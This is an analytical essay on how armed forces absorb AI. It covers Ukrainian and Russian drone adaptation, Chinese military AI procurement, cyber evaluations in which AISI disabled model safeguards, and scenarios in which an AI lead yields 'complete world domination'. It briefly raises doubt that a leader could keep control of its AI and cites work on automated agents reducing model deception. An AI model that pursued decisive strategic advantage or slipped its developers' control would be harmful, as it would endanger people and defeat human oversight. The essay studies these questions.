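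Some US military programmes move quickly. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone whose design its engineers had copied from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in combat against Iran. The United States gained from an enemy's invention because it could produce and field a copy quickly.

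### Which barriers would a major war remove?

Steckler expects a total war against an equal, such as China, to weaken most of the barriers without removing them all. Political obstacles would disappear first, since few members of Congress would argue over budget lines while the country was under attack. Bureaucracy would speed up for the same reason. Commanders would cling to familiar methods at first, then change them as they saw the harm those methods caused.

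Technical problems would attract more money and better engineers, though these might not be enough to solve the hardest ones. Testing would be faster, but commanders would still need some proof that a system would not endanger their own troops. That would push them towards large numbers of simple drones instead of the most advanced ones. Human approval of lethal force would remain a limit unless the fighting became much larger and faster than any seen so far.

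Industry and integration would be the hardest obstacles to overcome. Factories can expand, but the United States depends on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals, and it cannot build a replacement industry in a few months. New doctrine and training also take time, even when the need is urgent. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should have F-16 fighters, a proven aircraft, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

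Predictions about rapid adoption draw on past wars, and the examples vary. The Second World War is the usual example of rapid industrial change, but the United States had two years to prepare before it joined. The B-29 bomber went into production before its makers had finished testing it, and more were lost to engine trouble than to the enemy. In Iraq, troops urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Institutions at home may not move quickly for a war, even when it matters a great deal to the soldiers fighting it.

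Maven suggests that software may need less of a push. Its number of users doubled within about eight months of 2026, and in March the deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make it a permanent programme by the end of September. Adding users did not require finding new batteries or building a factory, although secure computing power was scarce. A limited war was thus enough to get tens of thousands more people using an AI system that had been in development for nine years. The war did not force the services to reorganise around the system, because they could bomb Iran without reorganising.

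## How far have Ukraine and China got without the best AI models?

American forces could bomb Iran without reorganising around Maven, but Ukraine had to change how it fought because Russia had more soldiers, guns and aircraft. It did so mostly with cheap drones, many of which carry no AI at all. China's best models, by contrast, are only months behind the American ones, but its army has not fought a large war since 1979.

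### From the front line to the workshop

Ukraine's usual attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with explosives that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces but cause over 80 per cent of Russian casualties. He was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20 and wants Western armies to learn from Ukraine, but other estimates of the casualty share are similar.

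In this account, how quickly Ukraine changes its drones matters more than the drones themselves. If Russian jammers block the frequency a brigade's drones use, the crews notice at once, and the brigade's workshop, which keeps spare parts and sometimes has its own engineers, tries a different radio. If that works, the crews tell other brigades through messaging groups and tell the manufacturer, which changes its next batch. Russia then jams the new frequency, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle can take months, weeks or sometimes days. American units often cannot work this way because contractors control the software and maintenance data for the units' equipment.

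Crews also need to know where to fly. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into a shared picture, much as Fighter Command's filter room did by telephone. A crew can then use its drone's short battery life to attack a target instead of searching for one. Zagorodnyuk says the time from spotting a target to striking it has fallen to minutes, and sometimes seconds.

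In 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, while ordinary brigades kept their own drones. This gave drone officers the career path that Rosen considers essential. Oleh Huit rose through the ranks in less than four years, while US Navy aviators waited decades for a similar rise. He bought his first drones for a platoon in the summer of 2022 and set up a drone company early in 2023. By January 2026 he was a lieutenant colonel commanding a drone brigade, according to the office of the President of Ukraine (2026).

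Since August 2025 units have also been able to choose much of their own equipment. They earn "ePoints" for hits that officials confirm from recordings, and spend them in an online state shop called Brave1 Market. For example, a unit earns 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one, according to Janes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* that more than 400 units received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and jamming or listening devices this way in the first year. Items in stock arrive in seven days on average.

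Ukraine's scheme rewards units for results, which are a better measure than the AI use that the Pentagon's strategy rewards. But the scheme can still distort what units do. At the rates above, four casualties earn more than a destroyed tank, and even a skilled unit earns little in a quiet sector. The ministry has since added points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded, which a count of hits would miss.

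Letting units choose also makes training and repair harder, because it led to what The Strategist describes as a "zoo of incompatible systems" by 2025. In response, Ukraine still lets the hardware vary but increasingly requires it to connect to shared software such as Delta.

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, expect 5 to 6 million in 2026. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine already made 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*), but he may have meant what the factories could make with enough money. Zelensky's office counted nearly 820,000 drone strikes on targets in 2025, or about one for every five drones Ukraine built that year. This ratio is rough because some drones only scout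 and others fly many missions.

### What AI guidance adds

Most FPV drones need a radio link to the pilot, and jamming can break it just before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then follows that target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to focus tracking in a good camera. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for about $70, and much of the software behind such systems is open-source. A frontier model would not help at this point in the attack, because it runs in a data centre that a jammed drone cannot connect to.

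The most quoted figures on AI-guided drones come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20 per cent without AI guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. The study relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and it counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. The rate without AI is also uncertain. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

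The table works out the cost of a hit from the middle of each range, with a $350 drone and a $70 module.

| Guidance | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, low estimate | 15% | 6.7 | $2,330 |
| Manual, high estimate | 40% | 2.5 | $875 |
| AI-guided | 75% | 1.3 | $560 |

The AI guidance module adds a fifth to the drone's price, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for instance from 40 to 49 per cent. It could therefore be worth buying even if its makers greatly exaggerate how well it works.

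Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones. More advanced drones are not always better, either. Early in 2026, German media quoted Ukrainian soldiers who said that many HX-2 drones, an AI-equipped model from the German company Helsing, had crashed soon after take-off in tests and seldom hit their targets. DW reports that Helsing disputes this. Bondar also says that, with the cheap cameras on most Ukrainian drones, the AI software can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

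Even this simple AI took time to spread. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. That year they began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the number Ukraine built. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that large-scale use began on FPV drones in 2025 and on medium-range drones in 2026. Ukraine was fighting for survival, the module was cheap and soldiers could learn to use it in a day at most, but getting from the demonstration to wide use still took about a year for FPV drones and about two years for medium-range drones.

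### How long each advance lasted

The drone analyst Samuel Bendett, cited by CEPA, estimated that Russia and Ukraine produced new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. CSIS found that an enemy could copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption made the AI software much harder to copy. Each side took ideas from the other. Russia's Lancet drone already had machine vision when Ukrainian developers set out to build an equivalent.

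Russia's best-documented adaptation is the Geran, its version of Iran's Shahed, a long-range drone that crashes into its target. Ukraine jams the satellite signals it navigates by. An antenna with more elements can cancel interference from more directions, so Russia went from four elements in 2023 to sixteen by March 2025. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May 2024, and Russian engineers apparently blamed the rise on a badly arranged antenna. Gerans were flying with a better antenna layout by January 2025.

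CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes this cycle as taking weeks rather than years. Russia could try out a part that quickly, but equipping the whole fleet took longer. In November 2023, a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem in a box taped to its tail, probably to report where Ukrainian defences had shot it down. Nearly all Gerans carried a standard version by June 2025, 19 months later. Russia was faster with a radio that lets drones relay signals to one another. It first used the radio in summer 2025 and had it in every series by early 2026.

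In 2026 the contest moved to interceptors, small drones that ram or blow up other drones. The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor, costs about $2,300, while the cheapest Shahed-type drone costs at least $35,000. Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). On 13 and 14 May Ukraine reported stopping 1,473 of 1,567 drones, or 94 per cent. At December's rate, about 310 drones would have got through instead of 94.

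Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which fly too fast for most of those interceptors. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), which blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to expect them. By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of the jet drones, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). A month later some units reported shooting down about 80 per cent.

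| Advance | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine uses interceptors on a large scale, from about March 2026 | Russia launches jet drones in quantity, June–July | 3–4 months |
| Russia's jet drones, from June 2026 | Ukraine shoots down just over half, late September | 3–4 months |

Each of these leads lasted about as long as the current research lead in AI. Neither response fully cancelled the advance. Ukraine's interceptors, for example, still work against slower drones. But an army that stopped adapting would have lost most of its advantage within a season.

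Ukraine's broader lead in organising for drone warfare lasted longer, though it also shrank. In The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military, says that Russia closed the gap in 2025 but never overtook Ukraine, which pulled ahead again in 2026. Russia set up its own drone service in November 2025, about a year and a half after Ukraine. In four months the new service recruited only 16 per cent of the students it wanted, and Russia's best drone unit, Rubicon, lowered its standards as it grew. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, says that the service also took drones and pilots away from the brigades that do the fighting. Britain made a similar mistake when it gave the navy's aircraft to the RAF. Putiata is not a neutral witness, but his account would explain why Russia could copy the structure of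 Ukraine's drone forces without quickly matching their results.

Russia remains a capable competitor. It lets volunteers and small workshops experiment, then pays to mass-produce whatever works in combat, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. CSIS thinks Russia has probably also used the V2U, a fully autonomous drone that chooses its own targets, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Researchers* reported that Russian guided bombs had become significantly more accurate that year despite Ukrainian jamming.

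### How much of this was Ukraine's own doing?

Ukraine had help that another army could not count on. The European Union set aside €6 billion for Ukrainian drones in one loan alone. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese parts in the first year of the war, and about 38 per cent still did in 2025. The Hornet, a medium-range drone that can partly guide itself, has hit Russian supply lines since spring 2026. It comes from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

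Satellite internet is the clearest case where access to a technology mattered. SpaceX's Starlink is fast and very hard to jam, and Russia has nothing comparable. In February 2026 Russian forces lost most of their access to it. That month Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, which Horowitz and colleagues credit largely to drones. The two events were so close together that it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better Ukrainian methods and how much from Russia's loss of Starlink. Ukraine depends on Starlink too. In October, Euronews reported that restrictions on American satellite services had threatened Ukraine's progress against jet drones (*Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*, 2026).

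The threat to Ukraine's existence also removed much of the kind of resistance that Steckler found in the American forces. A peacetime army could copy the points scheme and the workshops without getting the same urgency from its officers.

Above all, Ukraine has not faced an enemy with much better AI models, so the war doesn't show whether integration could overcome that disadvantage. Russia builds on open-weight models from Western and Chinese companies, and more than half of the AI-related components recovered from its drones came from American firms. Because both sides had similar access to the technology, as Germany and the Allies did with tanks in 1940, integration was likely to make most of the difference.

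### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanised war depends on engines and armour, and "informationized" war on networks and precision weapons. In the next stage, "intelligentized" war, AI helps commanders understand a battle and respond faster than the enemy can, while unmanned systems do more of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was "on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent forces.

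This is a theory of victory in Rosen's sense, but it is hard to say how far it has become doctrine, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) keeps its combat manuals secret. Outsiders can read about the kind of war the PLA expects, but not about what it teaches its brigades to do.

Procurement records are the best public evidence of adoption. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the same Georgetown University research centre, CSET, counts 2,857 AI contract awards from those two years. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one, though established state suppliers still led.

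The PLA also seeks to use new commercial models soon after their release. DeepSeek released the open-weight R1 in January 2025. In March, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber-warfare training system that would connect to "DeepSeek and other large models", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. By October, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* had found dozens of PLA documents from the previous six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The Jerusalem Post reported that Reuters saw a dozen such tenders but could not verify all of those Jamestown found.

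Two months from a model's release to a tender is quick, but issuing a tender is only the first step of integration. A tender shows that a unit wants a system, and a contract shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the system arrived, worked or changed how the unit fights. The Pentagon publishes user counts, though they are unreliable. The PLA publishes nothing comparable, so nobody outside it can measure how long its integration takes.

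There is little evidence from China's exercises. In 2021 Chinese state media reported that an AI opponent had beaten a prize-winning fighter pilot in a simulator. The military parade in September 2025 showed only that China has unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets.

China has been willing to reorganise its military. At the end of 2015 it created a Strategic Support Force to handle space, cyber and electronic warfare. In April 2024 it abolished that force and divided the work among three new ones, including an Information Support Force that runs the military's networks. Reliable networks are necessary for the kind of war that Chinese writers describe. But the Strategic Support Force lasted only eight years, which suggests that the first attempt had not worked well.

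### The army's doubts about itself

PLA newspapers have long complained about the army's officers. They use the slogan "five incapables" to describe commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. They also warn of "peace disease", the habits officers pick up when they never expect to fight. Chinese writers also criticise how poorly the services work together, which is a serious weakness for a plan that depends on sharing data among them.

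Slogans such as the "five incapables" are partly political, since they help leaders demand more training and loyalty, and they don't show how common the faults are. Frank criticism can also be a good sign, since the French army suffered in 1940 because it had discouraged such criticism. But the "five incapables" date from about 2015, and the complaint's persistence suggests that the problem is hard to fix.

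AI might help a weak commander understand a battle, but it could also make things worse, because an officer who cannot judge a situation cannot tell when the software is wrong. Chinese defence experts also have doubts about the technology. Sam Bresnick's 2024 review of dozens of Chinese journal articles found worries about military data, sensors and networks.

A military can make up for a lack of combat experience. The US Navy learned a good deal from war games before its first carrier battle in 1942, but it had officers who stayed long enough to use the results. Xi has been removing senior officers since 2023, including a defence minister, the head of the missile forces and, in October 2025, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the military. These removals make it harder to complete a long reform and may discourage officers from reporting failures.

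### AI Plus

In August 2025 China's government launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The government wants use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The programme addresses what Ding calls a diffusion deficit, but its main targets measure how widely people use AI, not how much their work changes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese approach that favours industry-specific models and higher factory output over matching human intelligence.

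Those factories may matter more to the PLA than the percentages. Chinese firms already supply the Geran's jet engines, relay radios and some of its antennas, and both sides in Ukraine buy most of their fibre-optic cable from China. The Pentagon's programme for cheap drones had ordered 22,320 by mid-2026, but suppliers had shipped fewer than 3,000. China could therefore probably replace its losses faster than the United States in a long war. Ukraine's factories improved their drones because front-line crews told them what had failed, and the PLA has not yet had to test whether its crews would do the same.

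## Could better AI remove the need for slow integration?

Ukraine can improve its drones only as fast as crews report failures and engineers and factories respond. Certifying a system for a Pentagon network can take more than a year. If AI could do most of this work, the side whose research produced the best model might also become the fastest at integration.

Many people who work on AI expect something like this. Williams (2026) describes their view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. They expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They think this will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, and that superintelligence will then transform the world much faster than electricity did. Williams notes that each claim is about both the direction of change and its speed.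 Someone can accept that AI will do more and more AI research and still doubt that it will soon make an army's slowness irrelevant.

### How a short lead could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the military version of this view the "dominance doctrine". Its summary contains little about integration, so the third step below fills that gap.

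1. AI systems learn to do most AI research, and the supply of skilled researchers no longer limits progress. Chips and energy still do, but AI may help with those too, for instance by designing faster chips.
2. The leading developer uses its best model to build the next one. It now progresses faster than rivals with weaker models, so a small lead grows.
3. The leader's AI agents write the software that connects a model to military data, test plans in simulation and train the staff. Integration takes weeks instead of years.
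4. The leader develops weapons that can disarm its rivals at little cost, and uses them or threatens to.

The result would be a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as one large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that if AI research accelerates sharply, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons. Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead might become a durable one. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Supporters of this view imagine weapons such as hacking that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that could stop a nuclear strike, and enormous drone swarms. They also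 assume that the leader can keep control of its own AI, which many who share their forecasts doubt.

A lead of the same length could become more valuable if AI speeds up research. Suppose a rival reaches each level of AI three months after the leader. At today's speed of research, the rival is behind by three months of progress. If AI makes research ten times faster on both sides, the same three-month lag puts the rival behind by as much progress as would now take 30 months.

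### What AI could do by late 2026

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

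AI does less well when answers are hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between its results on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. Those agents predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the result may not last.

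These findings are consistent, because the Anthropic agents could try many ideas and keep the best by measuring whether a fault had become rarer, while no such score exists for whether a research question is worth asking. But much AI research is measurable, since researchers can check whether a new training method improves a model's scores, whereas a war plan gets its real test only in a war. AI may therefore speed up research long before it speeds up integration, in which case new models would arrive faster than armed forces could absorb them.

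Some weapons research is also easy to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of looking for a mathematical way to break codes. Six experts on $20,000 a month each might produce one promising long shot a year, at a cost of about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so it would be worth making even if it were a million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea. This calculation assumes that the methods differ, since a thousand versions of the same bad method are worth no more than one. The paper also lists new ways to find submarines as cheap to check, but someone would eventually have to try those at sea.

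There is less evidence that having a lead helps a company extend it. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch deck, that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public one. A runaway lead could still appear in 2027, or might already exist among unreleased models.

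The Remote Labor Index is a useful but indirect test of how well AI could do the work of integration. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

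That is a lot of progress for 13 months, and it counts against the idea that AI is falling further behind on open-ended work. But the best model still failed on almost six projects in ten. Freelance projects also come with a client's instructions and files, whereas an officer who wants to connect a model to supply data must first find out who holds the data and persuade them to share it.

### How much time could AI save?

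If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon sets the pace. Let *p* be the share of integration that AI can speed up and *s* the number of times faster it makes that share:

new integration time = old integration time × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The table starts from an integration time of 24 months and assumes that the tasks follow one another.

| Share of the work AI can speed up | AI makes it 10 times faster | AI does it instantly |
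|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.6 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 13.2 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

Going from ten times faster to instant saves little time in any row of the table. It matters far more whether AI can take over a quarter of the work or nearly all of it, and nobody has measured that share for a military.

Even a moderate speed-up could change which country is ready first. In the example of the fielded lead, country A trained its model six months before country B but was ready three months after it, because A took nine months longer to integrate the model. If AI halves both integration times, the nine-month difference shrinks to 4.5 months, and A is ready a month and a half before B. Faster integration for everyone therefore favours the side that leads in research, without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

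### Cyber operations

A model that can hack is close to being the weapon itself. It needs computers, some software tools and a network to attack, but no factory or aircraft. If a better model can provide an advantage without much integration, it should be most likely to do so in hacking.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the most striking evidence. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI had left a weak path for the model to find in earlier simulations, but it planted none in this one. AISI spent five months building the network, and its chief executive expected the network to "hold for a lot longer" than it did. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

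| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026, so progress from failing every time to succeeding every time took only a few months. Even an average research lead of three or four months can therefore determine whether a model succeeds at a particular task.

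The test was still very different from a military operation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists the test's limits. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The result doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do damage. An armed force might need all three abilities, for example to enter an enemy's railway network in peacetime and wait there unnoticed until war began. It would also have to decide which networks were worth entering and how attacking them would help its other forces.

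American security agencies wanted the best model. By early June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Only months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Other agencies were eager to use Mythos but had no instructions from the White House on using it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*).

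Even so, access was slow and unreliable. CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after Anthropic announced the model (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By early July, CISA was reportedly using the model to search government code for flaws (Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that White House limits had cut off parts of the NSA from the newer Mythos 5. Days later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

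These reports support both sides. Six engineers were apparently enough to get Mythos into operations within about two months, which is very little integration work compared with training a carrier fleet. But CISA waited two months for full access, out of the roughly five months before a similar open-weight model appeared. The agencies' eagerness shows only that they expected Mythos to be useful. Nobody has published what the NSA achieved with it, or how much worse an older model would have done.

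Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), by contrast, said on 24 November that since September it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. The software, built for testing an organisation's own defences, lets AI agents search a network exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and run continuously. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

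The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Their tools were also noisy and easy to detect. This seems to show the value of integration, since the attackers gained a lot by putting good software around merely adequate models. But the resold access means that some may have used leading models. The NCSC is also more likely to hear about clumsy attacks than about a spy agency's careful ones.

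Mythos can be in demand while cheap models also succeed because criminals and spies choose targets differently. A criminal can try thousands of organisations and rob whichever has left a password exposed, so a cheap model will do. An intelligence agency usually wants to get into one particular network, which may be well defended, and it may need the newest model to do so. Research therefore matters most against hard targets, but this may not last, as the NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will reach the ability that Zero Energy revealed.

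Defenders need much more integration than attackers do. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, cites a maxim that all offensive problems are technical ones (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if its AI crashes a hospital's computers by mistake, but a hospital whose own defensive AI crashes them suffers the same harm as it would from an attack, so its managers have good reason to test such a system slowly. Repairs also take time. The Linux project, whose software runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month of autumn 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. Even if a country with the best model found its own flaws first, attackers could still exploit them until users installed the fixes.

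### What a better model cannot hurry

Outside cyber operations, much of the delay has little to do with thinking. Generous and colleagues note that work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade. AI might shorten the design work, but shipyards still have to cut and weld steel. Similarly, with Claude, Maven could process far more targets in Iran than American forces had weapons to strike.

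A model also cannot use data that nobody recorded, such as most of what American warships' sensors generate. A government can relax the legal reviews that slow targeting, but it would be accepting more mistakes. Trust depends on experience too. AI could run millions of simulated battles, but a ship's captain would still not know whether the simulated enemy behaved like the real one. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes endanger people, AI comes into use decades after its invention.

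In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients would not get the drugs much sooner. They criticise people who end the analysis there, because the useful next question is how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing drugs partly in simulation. The military equivalent would be asking which parts of a year-long security certification find real faults.

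The argument that integration is slow explains why progress in AI doesn't translate directly into power, but it can't be used to predict how quickly a frightened government might change. While fighting a war, Ukraine created a new military branch and let units buy their own drones. A government could also leave most of an old organisation alone and build a small new one around AI. That would be easiest for cyber operations and hardest for a navy.

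The time it takes to change hardware doesn't always protect the weaker side, either. Generous and colleagues warn that if a rival used AI to discover how to defeat American nuclear forces, the United States could not change its submarines or warheads in time. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, but admit that this could start an arms race. The danger depends partly on what the rival needs to exploit its discovery. Tracking submarines might take thousands of new sensors in the ocean, which would give the United States years to respond, while exploiting a flaw in command software might take only a program.

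### Would rivals wait?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one side could quietly build up a decisive lead. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country with level-30 AI might dominate one at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. A lead may therefore have to be very long to be decisive, and a follower has several ways to shorten it.

A rival can distil the leader's model or steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They thought a few months of quick fixes would not get a company to level four. Companies may have improved since then. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

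If theft failed, a desperate rival might sabotage the leader's data centres or even fire missiles at them. But it would have to notice the danger in time, which is difficult if the leader keeps its best models secret, and be willing to attack a nuclear power over something that had not happened yet. There is more historical precedent for theft, since the Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly with theft rather than an attack. The United States never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. A leader in AI might hesitate in the same way, although a weapon that could disarm a rival without killing many people would be more tempting to use.

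### Observations that would favour each side

| Observation | Would favour invention | Would favour integration |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead as AI does more of the research | Grows from months to years | Stays at a few months |
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Expert reviewers start to accept it | Reviewers keep rejecting it |
| Connecting a new model to military data | Agents finish in weeks with few staff | Staff spend months waiting for data and approvals |
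| Attacks on well-defended networks | Only the newest models succeed | Older models do nearly as well with good tools |

The research lead is the easiest of these to follow, because several groups already measure it for public models. It is also the easiest to misread, because a company could keep a runaway lead secret. Progress in connecting models to military data would be more informative, but armed forces rarely publish how long that work takes or what delays it.

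Cyber operations allow a cleaner experiment. AISI could add live defenders to a network like Zero Energy and have two teams attack it. One team would get the newest model with only basic tools, and the other would get a model six months older, the best available hacking software and several weeks to practise. Each team would have to get in, stay hidden for a month and then disable a chosen system. If the newest model won easily with so little preparation, the case for integration would have failed in cyber operations, where it was already weakest. If the practised team won, it would be hard to believe that a better model alone could win a war that also requires ships, shells and fuel.

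## Does competition over integration raise or lower the incentive for safety?

If a practised team with an older model can beat a beginner with the newest one, rivals have a reason to compete over integration as well as research. This could make them more careful, because a rival's slightly better model would worry them less, or more reckless, because a country that is behind in research would still have a chance of winning. Economists and philosophers have been building formal models of AI races since at least 2013. Hardly any of these treat integration separately, but it is easy to add to the simpler ones.

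### A race in which safety costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

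A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, so *e*, which the paper calls enmity, is what the team loses when a rival wins. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The next team can then work out whether to cut its precautions to win.

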